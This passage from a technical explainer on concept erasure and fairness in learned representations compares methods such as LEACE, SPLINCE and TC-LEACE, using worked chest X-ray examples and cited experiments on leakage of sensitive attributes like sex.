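Suppose only the woman at (1, 2) in the example has effusion. Then m is (0.25, 0.5), and the three methods give these results.

| Method | Patients with x₁ = 1 | Patients with x₁ = −1 | Average squared change | Covariance with effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean projection | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 2 | (0.25, 0) |
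| LEACE | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 | (0.25, 0.25) |
| SPLINCE | (1, 2) | (−1, −2) | 2 | (0.25, 0.5) |

If the hospital keeps its old classifier, the choice of method can change its decisions. For example, a classifier with weights (0, 1) that flags scores above 1.5 originally flags only the sick woman. It flags nobody after mean projection or LEACE. After SPLINCE, it flags her and the healthy man who now has the same representation.

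If the hospital retrains the classifier, these differences can disappear. The three methods turn a patient's x₁ into (x₁, 0), (x₁, x₁) or (x₁, 2x₁). A linear classifier on any of these can compute any multiple of x₁ plus a constant, and nothing else. Holstege and colleagues prove more generally that if two projections delete the same directions and the loss has a unique minimum, a classifier retrained without regularisation makes identical predictions on either. A linear classifier can also produce exactly the same set of scores after erasure as it can with weights orthogonal to Δ, so retraining gives the same classifier as constrained training with c = 0.

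Regularisation changes this because it penalises large weights. To compute the score x₁ in the example, a classifier needs weights whose squares sum to at least 1 after mean projection, 1/2 after LEACE and 1/5 after SPLINCE. The penalty therefore suppresses the task signal least after SPLINCE.

Holstege and colleagues trained classifiers to identify professors from biographies, using training data in which they had made gender and profession strongly associated. They chose the penalty on validation data. SPLINCE was more accurate than LEACE or mean projection on a test set without the association. The differences vanished when they made the penalty very small, as the theorem predicts. They also tested all 28 professions with the natural, weaker associations. Without retraining the classifier, accuracy was 78.4 per cent after mean projection and 81.1 per cent after LEACE or SPLINCE. After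 retraining, it was about 81.5 per cent for all three.

The choice matters most for large language models, whose final layer usually takes too much compute to retrain. For Llama 2 7B, Holstege and colleagues tried to remove occupational stereotypes while keeping factual gender information, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress". They measured how much each kind of information raised the odds that the model would continue a sentence with "he" rather than "she".

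| Llama 2 7B | Factor for stereotype | Factor for factual gender |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.6 | 15.7 |
| Mean-difference removal | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| LEACE | 0.85 | 12.1 |
| SPLINCE | 0.8 | 24.3 |

A factor of 1 would mean no effect. SPLINCE best kept the model's use of factual gender but strengthened it beyond the original level, so preserving the covariance did not preserve the model's behaviour. Holstege and colleagues have no theory of when SPLINCE should outperform LEACE, and they warn that its larger changes can distort the representation. When they applied SPLINCE to more layers, performance fell on a test of working out whom a pronoun refers to.

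### Nonlinear classifiers and classifiers written as text

A nonlinear classifier has no single weight vector to correct, so Xu and colleagues work with predicted probabilities instead. They start with a full classifier, which predicts the task label from everything, and a principal classifier, which predicts it only from the features to be excluded. Dividing one classifier's odds by the other's removes the contribution of those features:

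$$\text{new odds}=\frac{\text{full odds}}{\text{principal odds}}\times\text{odds from the base rate}$$

Suppose half of all patients have effusion, but 80 per cent of women do. Based on sex alone, a woman's odds are 4 to 1. If the full classifier gives her a probability of 90 per cent, or odds of 9 to 1, dividing by 4 gives new odds of 9 to 4, a probability of 69 per cent.

The division is valid if the excluded features are independent of the remaining ones among patients with the same diagnosis. This assumption fails if effusion shows up differently in men and women. When it holds, the new classifier satisfies equalised odds, because it depends only on the remaining features. It can still violate demographic parity if effusion is more common in one sex. The method also requires that no value of the features rules out either diagnosis, because that would make the odds zero or infinite.

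Some image models let users define a classifier in words. The model computes one embedding for an image and one for a caption such as "a photo of a doctor", and the dot product of the two is the score. The caption's embedding therefore acts as the weight vector w, and a user can correct it without any training. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) uses text prompts to find the unwanted directions, puts them in the columns of a matrix A, and multiplies each caption's embedding by

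$$P_0=I-A(A^{\top}A)^{-1}A^{\top}$$

With one column, this is the simple weight correction from earlier. A few prompts may describe an attribute poorly, so the method also uses pairs of captions that name the same class with different attributes, such as "a male doctor" and "a female doctor". The two captions should have the same embedding after the correction, so the method shrinks the directions in which such pairs differ most.

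The gap between men's and women's average scores depends on the difference between the average embeddings of their images. Directions found from captions only approximate that difference, so a caption embedding orthogonal to them can still score the two groups differently. Checking whether it does requires images of people whose sex is recorded.

### Checking the repair

1. Before starting, set aside people whose attribute is on record, and don't use them to estimate Δ, fit the erasure or train the classifier. The gap in the data used for a repair can be zero by construction, so only new people can show whether the repair worked.
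2. Measure the standardised group gap on these people and report its confidence interval. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men, the standard error is about 0.045. A measured gap of zero would then be compatible with a true gap of up to 0.09, or an AUROC of 0.525.
3. Train a flexible attacker on the repaired scores and test it on people it has not seen, because equal averages can hide other differences. Compare the groups' positive rates at every threshold in use.
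4. Compare true and false positive rates between the groups. A repair that equalises the average scores of all women and all men can leave or create a gap among people with the same diagnosis.
5. Compare accuracy at the task before and after the repair, for each group separately. Reset the threshold first, so that a shift in the scores doesn't look like a loss of information.
6. If the repair changed the representation, train new linear and nonlinear probes on it. The linear probe's AUROC on new people should be close to 0.5, and the nonlinear probe's AUROC indicates what a more determined recipient could recover.
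7. Retrain the task classifier on the changed representation, as a customer would, and repeat steps 2 to 5. In the biography test in *LEACE*, erasure reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.198 to 0.084 with the old classifier, but the gap rose to 0.158 after retraining.
8. Repeat the check whenever the network or the patient population changes, because either can change Δ.

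## When the task label is itself associated with the attribute

In the two-entry example from the chest X-ray audits, being a woman raises x₁ by 2 and effusion raises x₂ by 2. Women make up 80 per cent of the patients with effusion and 20 per cent of those without it. To hide sex in these data, a hospital has to decide which men and women to compare.

If the hospital compares all the women with all the men, the attribute direction is (2, 1.2), as before. The second entry is 2 × (0.8 − 0.2), because more of the women are ill. If it compares only patients with the same diagnosis, the difference on x₂ disappears and the within-label direction is (2, 0).

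The weights (0, 1) are orthogonal to the within-label direction. They ignore x₁, yet women still average 1.6 and men 0.4. The weights (−0.6, 1) from the previous section are orthogonal to the population direction and give these average scores:

| | With effusion | Without effusion | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.8 | −1.2 | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × (−1.2) = 0.4 |
| Men | 2 | 0 | 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4 |

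The overall averages are equal, but women now score 1.2 lower than men with the same diagnosis. Equal averages require this gap because a larger share of women are ill.

This makes it worse at finding effusion. The scores have a standard deviation of √(0.36 + 1) = 1.17 in each of the four cells. Pick one sick and one healthy patient at random:

| Pair | Share of pairs | Difference in average score | Chance that the sick patient scores higher |
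|---|---|---|---|
| Sick woman, healthy man | 64% | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| Two patients of the same sex | 32% | 2 | 0.89 |
| Sick man, healthy woman | 4% | 3.2 | 0.97 |

Weighting each chance by its share of pairs gives an effusion AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.92 for the weights (0, 1). With a threshold of 0.4, halfway between the sick and healthy averages, the hospital would miss 37 per cent of sick women and 9 per cent of sick men. With the weights (0, 1) and the corresponding threshold, it would miss 16 per cent of each group.

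### Why no informative classifier meets both conditions

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable. Let π₁ be the share of women with effusion, π₀ the share of men, and β = π₁ − π₀, which is 0.6 in the example. Suppose a score averages g₁ for sick patients and g₀ for healthy ones, whatever their sex. The women's average is then g₀ + π₁(g₁ − g₀), the men's is g₀ + π₀(g₁ − g₀), and the difference is

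$$\beta\,(g_1-g_0)$$

If β is not zero, the two sexes have the same average only when g₁ = g₀, which means the sick and the healthy also have the same average. This is the linear half of their Proposition 1, and it holds however the data are distributed.

The same algebra applies to nonlinear classifiers if we replace the average score with the share of patients whose score falls in any given range. A score that is independent of sex both overall and within each diagnosis must therefore be independent of the diagnosis. A more powerful eraser cannot avoid this. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), for example, goes beyond linear methods but still aims for independence across the population. When β is not zero, even a perfect version of its method would either leave information about the attribute within labels or remove all information about the label.

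The conflict disappears when β is zero, but meeting one condition still doesn't guarantee the other. He and colleagues give an example in which the label and the attribute are independent coin flips and the representation records only whether they match. The representation alone reveals nothing about the attribute, but anyone who also knows the label can work out the attribute exactly.

For decisions, the conflict is between demographic parity and equalised odds. Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate it with an invented bank that shortlists mortgage applicants. A third of the experienced workers who apply would repay on time, but only a tenth of the young ones would. If the bank shortlists 70 per cent of good payers and 30 per cent of bad payers in both groups, it satisfies equalised odds but takes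 43 per cent of the experienced applicants and 34 per cent of the young. It could satisfy demographic parity by taking 30 per cent of each group, and still shortlist 70 per cent of the good payers in each, but it would then shortlist 26 per cent of the young bad payers and 10 per cent of the experienced ones.

### What the label gives away by itself

Someone who knows only a patient's diagnosis can already guess the patient's sex better than chance. Rank patients by diagnosis, and compare a random woman with a random man. In the example, she is sick and he is healthy in 64 per cent of pairs, the reverse holds in 4 per cent, and the other 32 per cent are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80. In general it is

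$$\frac12+\frac{|\beta|}{2}$$

He and colleagues call this the imputation ceiling, borrowing the idea of imputation from Jayaraman and Evans.

If a score contains no information about sex beyond the diagnosis, its AUROC for sex is ½ + β(A − ½), where A is its AUROC for effusion. For the weights (0, 1), this is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.42 = 0.75. A more accurate classifier of this kind reveals more about sex, up to the ceiling of 0.80, which is the AUROC of the diagnosis itself.

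An AUROC above the ceiling therefore proves that the score leaks something beyond the label, but one below it doesn't rule out such a leak. The score may rank men and women with different diagnoses so badly that the overall AUROC stays low even if the score leaks sex among people with the same diagnosis. To find that leak, He and colleagues use a conditional AUROC. The auditor calculates the AUROC for sex separately among the sick and the healthy, then averages the two, weighting each by its number of woman–man pairs. The auditor also needs to check the separate values, since the average can hide a leak that affects only one of the groups.

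| Weights | AUROC for sex, all patients | AUROC for sex, same diagnosis | AUROC for effusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.37, 1), from ordinary training | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| (0, 1) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| (−0.6, 1) | 0.51 | 0.23 | 0.76 |

Ordinary training exceeds the ceiling of 0.80, so a test on all patients would detect its leak. (−0.6, 1) would look nearly perfect on the same test. But ward staff who already know the diagnoses learn more about sex from its scores than from either of the others, since an AUROC of 0.23 indicates as large a leak as one of 0.77.

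### Erasing only what the label does not reveal

The same split applies to the whole representation. Let q be the share of patients with effusion. Among patients with diagnosis y, let c_y be the covariance between representation and sex, ρ_y the share of women, and m_y the average representation. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,Z)=(1-q)\,c_0+q\,c_1+q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(m_1-m_0)$$

The c terms come from differences between men and women with the same diagnosis, and the last term comes from the association between sex and diagnosis. In the example, c₀ and c₁ are both 0.16 × (2, 0) = (0.32, 0). Sick and healthy patients differ on average by (1.2, 2), so the last term is 0.25 × 0.6 × (1.2, 2) = (0.18, 0.30). The total is (0.50, 0.30), a quarter of the population direction, as expected when half the patients are women.

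LEACE makes the total zero. If the sick and the healthy still have different averages after erasure, the last term is not zero, so the c terms must cancel it. Global erasure that keeps a linear signal for the task must therefore leave some linear leakage within labels. SPLINCE cannot avoid this either, because it deliberately preserves the covariance with the label. The formula also supports Ravfogel and colleagues' suspicion that hiding gender across their whole dataset of biographies need not hide it within each profession.

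He and colleagues propose Task-Conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which makes c₀ and c₁ zero and leaves the last term alone. It whitens the representations as LEACE does, removes the one or two directions in which the whitened c₀ and c₁ point, and restores the original scale. To fit it, the hospital needs patients whose sex and diagnosis are both recorded. It can then apply the fitted transformation to new patients without knowing their sex or diagnosis.

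In the example, TC-LEACE replaces x₁ with its best linear estimate from x₂. A classifier retrained on the result can use only x₂, which gives an AUROC of 0.92 for effusion. After LEACE, a linear classifier can use only −0.6x₁ + x₂, which gives 0.76.

A hospital can estimate the cost of global erasure before carrying it out. Suppose that, within each sex, the scores of sick and healthy patients follow bell curves of equal width whose averages are t standard deviations apart. If erasure leaves t unchanged, then afterwards

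$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{sick women, healthy men}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1-\beta)\,t}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \text{AUROC}_{\text{sick men, healthy women}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{(1+\beta)\,t}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

When β is positive, the first kind of pair is more common, and the classifier ranks it less accurately. In the example, the ordinarily trained classifier has an AUROC of 0.91 within each sex, so t is 1.88. The formulas then give 0.70 for the first kind of pair and 0.98 for the second. Weighting all the pairs gives a predicted AUROC of 0.78, compared with a true value of 0.76.

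### Chest tubes in X-rays

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The sensitive attribute was a chest tube. Doctors insert the tube to drain the air, so it reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 88 per cent also showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11 per cent of the rest. That makes β about 0.77 and the imputation ceiling 0.886.

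They imagined a hospital that shares embeddings with a partner for research on pneumothorax. The partner knows which of its own patients had tubes. They fitted the eraser on one set of patients, trained two attackers (logistic regression and a small neural network) on another, and tested on a third. For the conditional test, the attackers also received the true diagnosis. These are the results for RAD-DINO embeddings.

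| AUROC | No erasure | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passed two common audits. A linear probe for the tube scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, as the method guarantees. On new patients, the attack scored 0.804, which was below the ceiling, so a comparison with the diagnosis alone found no extra leak. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the attack scored 0.771, while attacks trained on shuffled tube labels rarely exceeded 0.578. Testing on all patients would also make TC-LEACE appear to leak more than LEACE, although the two leaked about equally within diagnoses.

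The linear classifier's AUROC fell by 0.176 after LEACE and by only 0.042 after TC-LEACE. As the example predicts, most of the loss under LEACE (0.128, or 73 per cent) came from pairs of images that differed in whether they showed a tube. The formulas predicted a loss of 0.146 from these pairs. The classifier's AUROC for separating treated pneumothoraces from images with neither a tube nor a pneumothorax fell from 0.95 before erasure to 0.61 after LEACE.

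Some of the information TC-LEACE preserves could be undesirable, because pneumothorax classifiers are known to use the tube as a shortcut. But TC-LEACE also scored higher than LEACE on pairs with no tube in either image (0.854 against 0.808), so it preserved useful information besides the shortcut.

TC-LEACE did not reduce the leak within diagnoses any more than LEACE did, perhaps partly because it had too little data. Each fit had only about 100 images with a tube and no pneumothorax, too few to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions accurately. When He and colleagues fitted both methods on the embeddings to be released, logistic regression could still detect the tube after LEACE, with AUROCs of 0.564 among images without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. After TC-LEACE, the AUROCs were 0.502 and 0.483. The neural network still reached 0.655, since neither method protects against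 nonlinear attacks.

They also tested a published defence that subtracts from each embedding the average for patients with the same attribute value, much as Kim and colleagues did in their audit of X-ray models. This increased the leak within diagnoses. For BiomedCLIP, the neural network's conditional AUROC rose from 0.803 to 0.946. The two-entry example shows how this can happen. Suppose the representation held only x₂, which is unrelated to sex among patients with the same diagnosis. Subtracting 1.6 from every woman's x₂ and 0.4 from every man's would put women 1.2 below men with the same diagnosis, and the AUROC for sex would rise from 0.5 to 0.80.

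### Weaker associations in photographs of faces

One pair of medical labels cannot show how the results depend on β, so He and colleagues repeated the test on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling" and "wearing lipstick". They used 85 pairs of attributes, treating one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as sensitive, with |β| between 0 and 0.68. They took the embeddings from four general-purpose image models.

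After LEACE, conditional AUROC still averaged 0.86 to 0.90, depending on the model, and 91.5 to 97.3 per cent of the original conditional leakage remained. Most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear. For CLIP, logistic regression with access to the task label averaged only 0.58, rising to 0.62 for the third of pairs with the strongest associations.

The AUROC loss for linear classifiers depended heavily on β. In the third of label-attribute pairs with the strongest association, LEACE lowered AUROC by 0.031 to 0.039 through its effect on pairs of images that differed in the sensitive attribute. TC-LEACE avoided about two-thirds of that loss. In the third with the weakest association, it did very slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can remove two directions where LEACE removes one. Averaged over all 85 label-attribute pairs, its advantage was not statistically significant after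 correcting for multiple tests. The choice of method therefore matters mainly when label and attribute are strongly associated, and the evidence that it matters in medicine comes from one hospital and one attribute.

### The cost of equal rates

Zhao and Gordon (2019) had already proved, in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, that under demographic parity the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' rates of positive labels. In the example, where 80 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men are sick, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.6.

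If 80 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men are sick, and a hospital flags half of each group, it must be wrong about at least 30 per cent of the women and 30 per cent of the men. Flagging some other equal share of both groups can move errors from one sex to the other, but it cannot bring the sum of the two error rates below 60 per cent. This minimum applies to every classifier, linear or not. If the shares flagged differ a little between the groups, the minimum falls by the size of that difference.

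The weights (−0.6, 1) come close to the limit. With a threshold of 0.4, they flag 52 per cent of women and 48 per cent of men, and misclassify 31 per cent of each group. The weights (0, 1) misclassify only 16 per cent of each group, but flag 70 per cent of women and 30 per cent of men.

Parity can raise the error rate much less when a classifier already makes many mistakes. Zhao and Gordon predicted who had a high income from US census records, in which 31.0 per cent of men and 11.3 per cent of women did. With ordinary training, the error rates for men and women added up to 27.5 per cent, more than the 19.7-point minimum that parity requires. Training against an adversary that predicted gender cut the gap in positive rates from 18.9 to 3.2 points, while the overall error rate rose only from 15.7 to 16.6 per cent. Giving the adversary ten times the weight reduced the gap only slightly further,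 to 2.8 points, and raised the error rate to 20.1 per cent.

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) responds to this limit by considering an alternative goal, equal error rates, which a perfect classifier always meets.

### Hiding everything except the label

TC-LEACE protects one named attribute. A stricter goal, known as least privilege, is a representation that reveals nothing about any attribute beyond what the task label reveals. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) proves that a useful representation usually cannot meet this goal.

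They measure usefulness by how much a representation multiplies the accuracy of the best guess of the task label. If half of all patients have effusion and a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time, the factor is 1.6. They measure leakage the same way, by comparing the accuracy of an attacker who has both the representation and the true label with that of one who has only the label. They prove that the largest leakage factor over all possible attributes is at least the usefulness factor.

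The proof assumes that the input never determines the label with certainty, so any image could have either diagnosis. Otherwise, the hospital could compute the label exactly and release only that. When labels are uncertain, even a prediction alone reveals something beyond the true label. An attacker who sees the output of a classifier that is right 80 per cent of the time knows what it predicted for each image, while someone with only the true diagnosis would have to guess it.

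Stadler and colleagues ran tests on photographs of faces, using each of 12 attributes in turn as the task. For every task, the network's features improved predictions of at least one other attribute by a larger factor than they improved predictions of the task label. For example, features trained to detect smiling helped to identify white people. When the researchers trained the network to hide whichever attribute leaked most, another attribute exceeded the limit instead, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect.

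The theorem is less discouraging for a hospital that needs to protect only a few attributes. It guarantees that some attribute leaks, but that attribute may be harmless, and the theorem doesn't prevent the hospital from protecting sex or treatment history. It does mean that an auditor should retest the hospital's other listed attributes after erasing one.

### Choosing a target

Hiding the attribute entirely makes most sense when the recipient doesn't know the label and has no need to learn it, because anything the label reveals about the attribute would be new to them. Jayaraman and Evans argue that learning a population-wide pattern from a model can be a privacy risk in itself if the attacker didn't already know the pattern. Stadler and colleagues add that people may not realise what a label reveals. In their data, a photograph's "attractive" label was correlated with gender, so someone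 who agreed to be rated for attractiveness would also reveal something about their gender.

Parity also makes sense when the labels can't be trusted. If the label records who was hired in the past, an eraser that works within each label will preserve any discrimination in those decisions. Bargh and colleagues point out that parity can be checked without labels, which helps explain its use in the Dutch human rights institute's framework for assessing discrimination. They recommend finding out whether the groups' true rates differ before relying on parity.

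The case for revealing as much about the attribute as the label does is stronger for diagnosis. In *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) share Hardt and colleagues' objection that parity rules out a perfect diagnosis, and give the example of breast cancer, which is far more common in women. They accept that parity may be a reasonable aim when a hospital is allocating scarce resources or deciding whom to treat first.

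The within-label direction may also transfer better to another hospital. If β is 0.3 there instead of 0.6, the population direction changes from (2, 1.2) to (2, 0.6), and the weights (−0.6, 1) now give women an average score 0.6 lower than men's. The within-label direction is still (2, 0), so the weights (0, 1) are still orthogonal to it. This advantage disappears if the disease looks different in the new hospital's patients. Petersen and colleagues warn that neither kind of independence is guaranteed to carry over to new data.

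One drawback of within-label independence is that the same score can mean different things for men and women. With the weights (0, 1), a score of 1 is exactly halfway between the sick and healthy averages, so it favours neither diagnosis. A patient with that score has the same chance of effusion as before the X-ray, 80 per cent for a woman and 20 per cent for a man. A doctor who reads the score as a probability will be wrong about at least one of them. Petersen and colleagues also note that a single label can cover mild and severe disease. If men with effusion tend to arrive sicker than women with effusion, making their scores match would mean giving different scores to equally sick patients.

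A hospital that prepares a separate version for each recipient's target risks leaking the sensitive attribute if the recipients can pool their files. In the example, a triage service would receive −0.6x₁ + x₂ and a research partner would receive x₂. Subtracting the second from the first gives −0.6x₁, which identifies sex with an AUROC of 0.92 even among patients with the same diagnosis.

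## How an orthogonal classifier can still leak

A classifier whose weights are orthogonal to Δ gives men and women the same average score. But a recipient may still learn a patient's sex from the spread of the scores, from which patients pass the threshold, or from several outputs combined. The weights may also no longer be orthogonal to Δ when the classifier is used on new patients.

### Equal averages with unequal spread

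Suppose both sexes' scores follow bell curves centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for men and 2 for women. The standardised group gap is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5, but a much larger share of women than men score above a high threshold.

| Threshold | Women flagged | Men flagged | Women among the flagged, if the groups are equally large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 66% |
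| 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 87% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 0.1% | 98% |

A threshold of 2 is two standard deviations above the men's average but only one above the women's. By the earlier formula for decisions, someone who sees the flag can guess sex with a balanced accuracy of 56.8 per cent. The Gaussian model gave the same positive rates at a cosine of 0.5 and a threshold of 1.5, but with an AUROC of 0.76. An auditor who looked only at AUROCs would find the leak in that classifier but miss this one.

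A recipient of the scores can do better by guessing "woman" for any score above 1.36 or below −1.36, where the women's curve is higher, and "man" for any score in between. This rule is right for 50 per cent of women and 83 per cent of men, a balanced accuracy of 66 per cent. Logistic regression on the score cannot learn this rule, so the auditor needs a more flexible attacker. The auditor could also detect the leak by comparing the groups' standard deviations and their positive rates at every threshold.

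Unequal spread arises when the within-group covariance differs between the groups, say Σ₁ for women and Σ₀ for men. The variances of their scores are then wᵀΣ₁w and wᵀΣ₀w. *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) adds a limit on the difference to the training of a support vector machine:

$$\left|\,w^{\top}(\Sigma_1-\Sigma_0)\,w\,\right|\le c$$

In the example, the difference is 4 − 1 = 3. A limit on this difference is harder to use than a limit on the covariance between score and attribute, because women's scores usually vary more in some directions and men's in others, which makes the optimization problem non-convex. Matching averages and variances makes the two score distributions identical only if both are Gaussian.

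### Equal averages with unequal decisions

The result of Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint is the same for every row of the table above, even though the gap in positive rates ranges from 0 to 15 percentage points. In *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020) prove that constraints of this kind do not depend on the constant b, although changing b moves people across the threshold.

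A flexible classifier can also satisfy the constraint by changing a few scores a lot. Suppose a hospital has 100 men and 100 women, and the women's scores average 0.5 higher. Lowering the scores of five unflagged women by 10 points each would equalise the averages without changing any decisions. Lohaus and colleagues argue that complex classifiers tend to do this because it reduces their accuracy only slightly.

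They tested the constraint with its limit set to zero. The table shows results on test data for linear classifiers without and then with the constraint. The sensitive attribute is sex in the first three rows and race in the last two.

| Dataset and prediction | Gap in average scores | Gap in positive rates | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA photographs, smiling | 0.51 → 0.02 | 25 → 21 points | 16% → 16% |
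| Dutch census, income level | 0.59 → 0.03 | 17 → 3 points | 19% → 23% |
| US census, high income | 0.86 → 0.00 | 25 → 0 points | 19% → 24% |
| COMPAS, rearrest | 0.47 → 0.01 | 20 → 3 points | 34% → 42% |
| US communities, violent crime | 3.25 → 0.09 | 65 → 15 points | 16% → 27% |

On CelebA, the constraint removed nearly all of the gap in average scores but hardly any of the gap in decisions. Someone who saw only the decision could still guess a person's sex with a balanced accuracy of about 60 per cent. The constraint worked much better on the Dutch and COMPAS data. On the US census data, it equalised the decisions only by making them nearly the same for everyone. A more flexible classifier on the census data still had a 20-point gap in decisions, compared with 21 points without the constraint, even though its average scores were almost equal.

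SearchFair, a method proposed by Lohaus and colleagues, adds a penalty for favouring one group, trains a classifier, and measures the gap in positive rates between the groups in the classifier's actual decisions. It then adjusts the penalty's weight and retrains until the gap is close to zero. Lohaus and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the gap changes smoothly with the weight. If the classifier favours women at one weight and men at another, it must therefore favour neither at some weight in between.

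On CelebA, SearchFair reduced the gap in positive rates to 2 points and raised the error rate to 19 per cent, but the groups' average scores still differed by 0.42. The method suits a hospital that releases only decisions at one fixed threshold, but a hospital that releases scores could still have a substantial leak. Changing the threshold means measuring the positive rates again.

### Several flags, or several classes

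Let x₁ be 1 for patients with effusion and −1 for the rest, and define x₂ the same way for pneumonia. As an artificial example, suppose that every woman has both conditions or neither, that every man has exactly one, and that the four combinations of conditions are equally common.

| Representation | Effusion flag | Pneumonia flag | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | yes | yes | woman |
| (−1, −1) | no | no | woman |
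| (1, −1) | yes | no | man |
| (−1, 1) | no | yes | man |

Both sexes average (0, 0), so Δ is zero, every classifier is orthogonal to it, and LEACE would change nothing. Half the women and half the men have effusion, so the effusion flag alone reveals nothing about sex, and neither does the pneumonia flag. But anyone who receives both flags can work out every patient's sex, because the flags match for women and differ for men.

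Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, construct a single four-class classifier with the same leak. The classifier has a weight vector for each class, (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), and predicts the class with the highest score. A patient at (1, 1) gets the scores 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the classifier predicts the first class. The predicted class identifies the patient's quadrant, and therefore the patient's sex.

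The predicted class leaks gender even though all four scores have the same average for men and women, because choosing the highest score is a nonlinear step. One class scores higher than another on one side of a straight line, so a class has the highest score only where a representation is on the right side of several lines at once. Ravfogel and colleagues prove more generally that if straight lines divide the representations into regions that each contain only one group, some classifier with one class per region reveals the attribute as completely as one likes.

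This example also shows that a linear test can miss a leak. With weights (1, 1), women score 2 or −2 and men score 0. The AUROC is 0.5, but the absolute value of the score identifies every patient's sex.

Each flag would pass an audit on its own. To catch the leak, an auditor has to treat everything one recipient can obtain as a single output. For two flags, this means comparing how often each of the four combinations occurs among women and among men. Ten flags have 1,024 combinations, too many to compare one by one in most samples, so the auditor should train an attacker on all the flags together and test it on people who weren't in the training data.

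### When a yes-or-no decision is safe

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a more reassuring theorem for binary attributes and yes-or-no decisions. It covers predictors that compute a linear score from their input and output one of two fixed probabilities, depending on which side of a threshold the score falls. If every such predictor extracts less than ε of information about the attribute from the representation, the same bound holds for what they can extract from a linear classifier's decision.

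Any guess about the sensitive attribute that uses only the classifier's decision can change only where that decision changes, which is at the threshold of a linear score. The guess is therefore itself a linear classifier with a threshold, which the premise already covers. This argument fails for four classes, because a guess based on the predicted class may need more than one linear boundary.

A second result states the guarantee in terms of accuracy. If the groups are equally large and no linear reader with a cut-off beats 50 per cent accuracy by ε or more, the groups' positive rates can differ by at most 2ε, however unevenly the attribute is spread across the task labels. This agrees with the formula for decisions, in which a gap of 2ε gives an accuracy of 50 per cent plus ε.

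The example of unequal spread does not contradict either result, because it violates their premise. A reader that applies a cut-off of 2 to the score reaches an accuracy of 56.8 per cent. When the averages are equal, a linear reader judged by a convex loss, as in logistic regression, does no better than a constant guess, but some cut-offs can still reveal the attribute. The four kinds of patient also violate the premise, because a reader with weights (1, 1) and a cut-off of 1 picks out half the women and none of the men, which gives an accuracy of 75 per cent.

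The premise is very demanding. If the groups are equally large and no cut-off on any linear score beats a coin toss, a theorem by Cramér and Wold implies that the groups' representations have identical distributions. No classifier, linear or not, could then tell the groups apart. LEACE equalises only the groups' average representations, so a hospital that has applied it cannot cite the theorem as proof that a decision is safe. Measuring each group's positive rate directly is easier than checking the premise.

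Ravfogel and colleagues tested their results on BERT representations of the Bias in Bios biographies. To erase gender information, they trained a projection and a linear gender predictor against each other. Afterwards, linear models predicted gender at most 2 per cent better than guessing the majority. For 15 random pairs of professions, ordinary binary classifiers revealed much less about gender than the original representations did, but classifiers trained specifically to leak gender still revealed some.

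The protection failed when the classifier had more classes. The researchers trained classifiers with 2 to 64 classes so that the winning class would reveal gender, and 4 to 8 classes were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. These classes did not correspond to professions, so the experiment shows what a malicious classifier could do with the erased representations, but it does not measure how much an ordinary classifier with 28 professions would leak.

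### Readers that are not linear

Even if x has the same average for women and men, quantities computed from x can have different averages. In the example of unequal spread, the squared score averages 4 for women and 1 for men. In the example with four kinds of patient, the product x₁x₂ is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man. A neural network can approximate such quantities in its hidden layer and then apply a linear classifier to them. This is how small networks could still predict sex from X-ray features after linear removal.

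One response is to compute many nonlinear quantities from each representation and apply linear erasure to those. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains that this only makes the averages of the new quantities equal across groups, so an attacker may still recover the sensitive attribute by applying a further nonlinear step to them. The approach would guarantee independence from the attribute only if the new quantities were roughly Gaussian.

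More recent methods compare the groups' whole distributions. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) call the problem largely open. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, they look for an orthogonal projection that makes the two distributions match. They measure the mismatch with the maximum mean discrepancy, which for their choice of kernel is zero only when the distributions are identical. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep, and keeping fewer hides more about the attribute but also loses more of the other information. In practice, this measure can be small while the groups' averages still differ slightly, so they also offer a version that first applies a projection based on LEACE.

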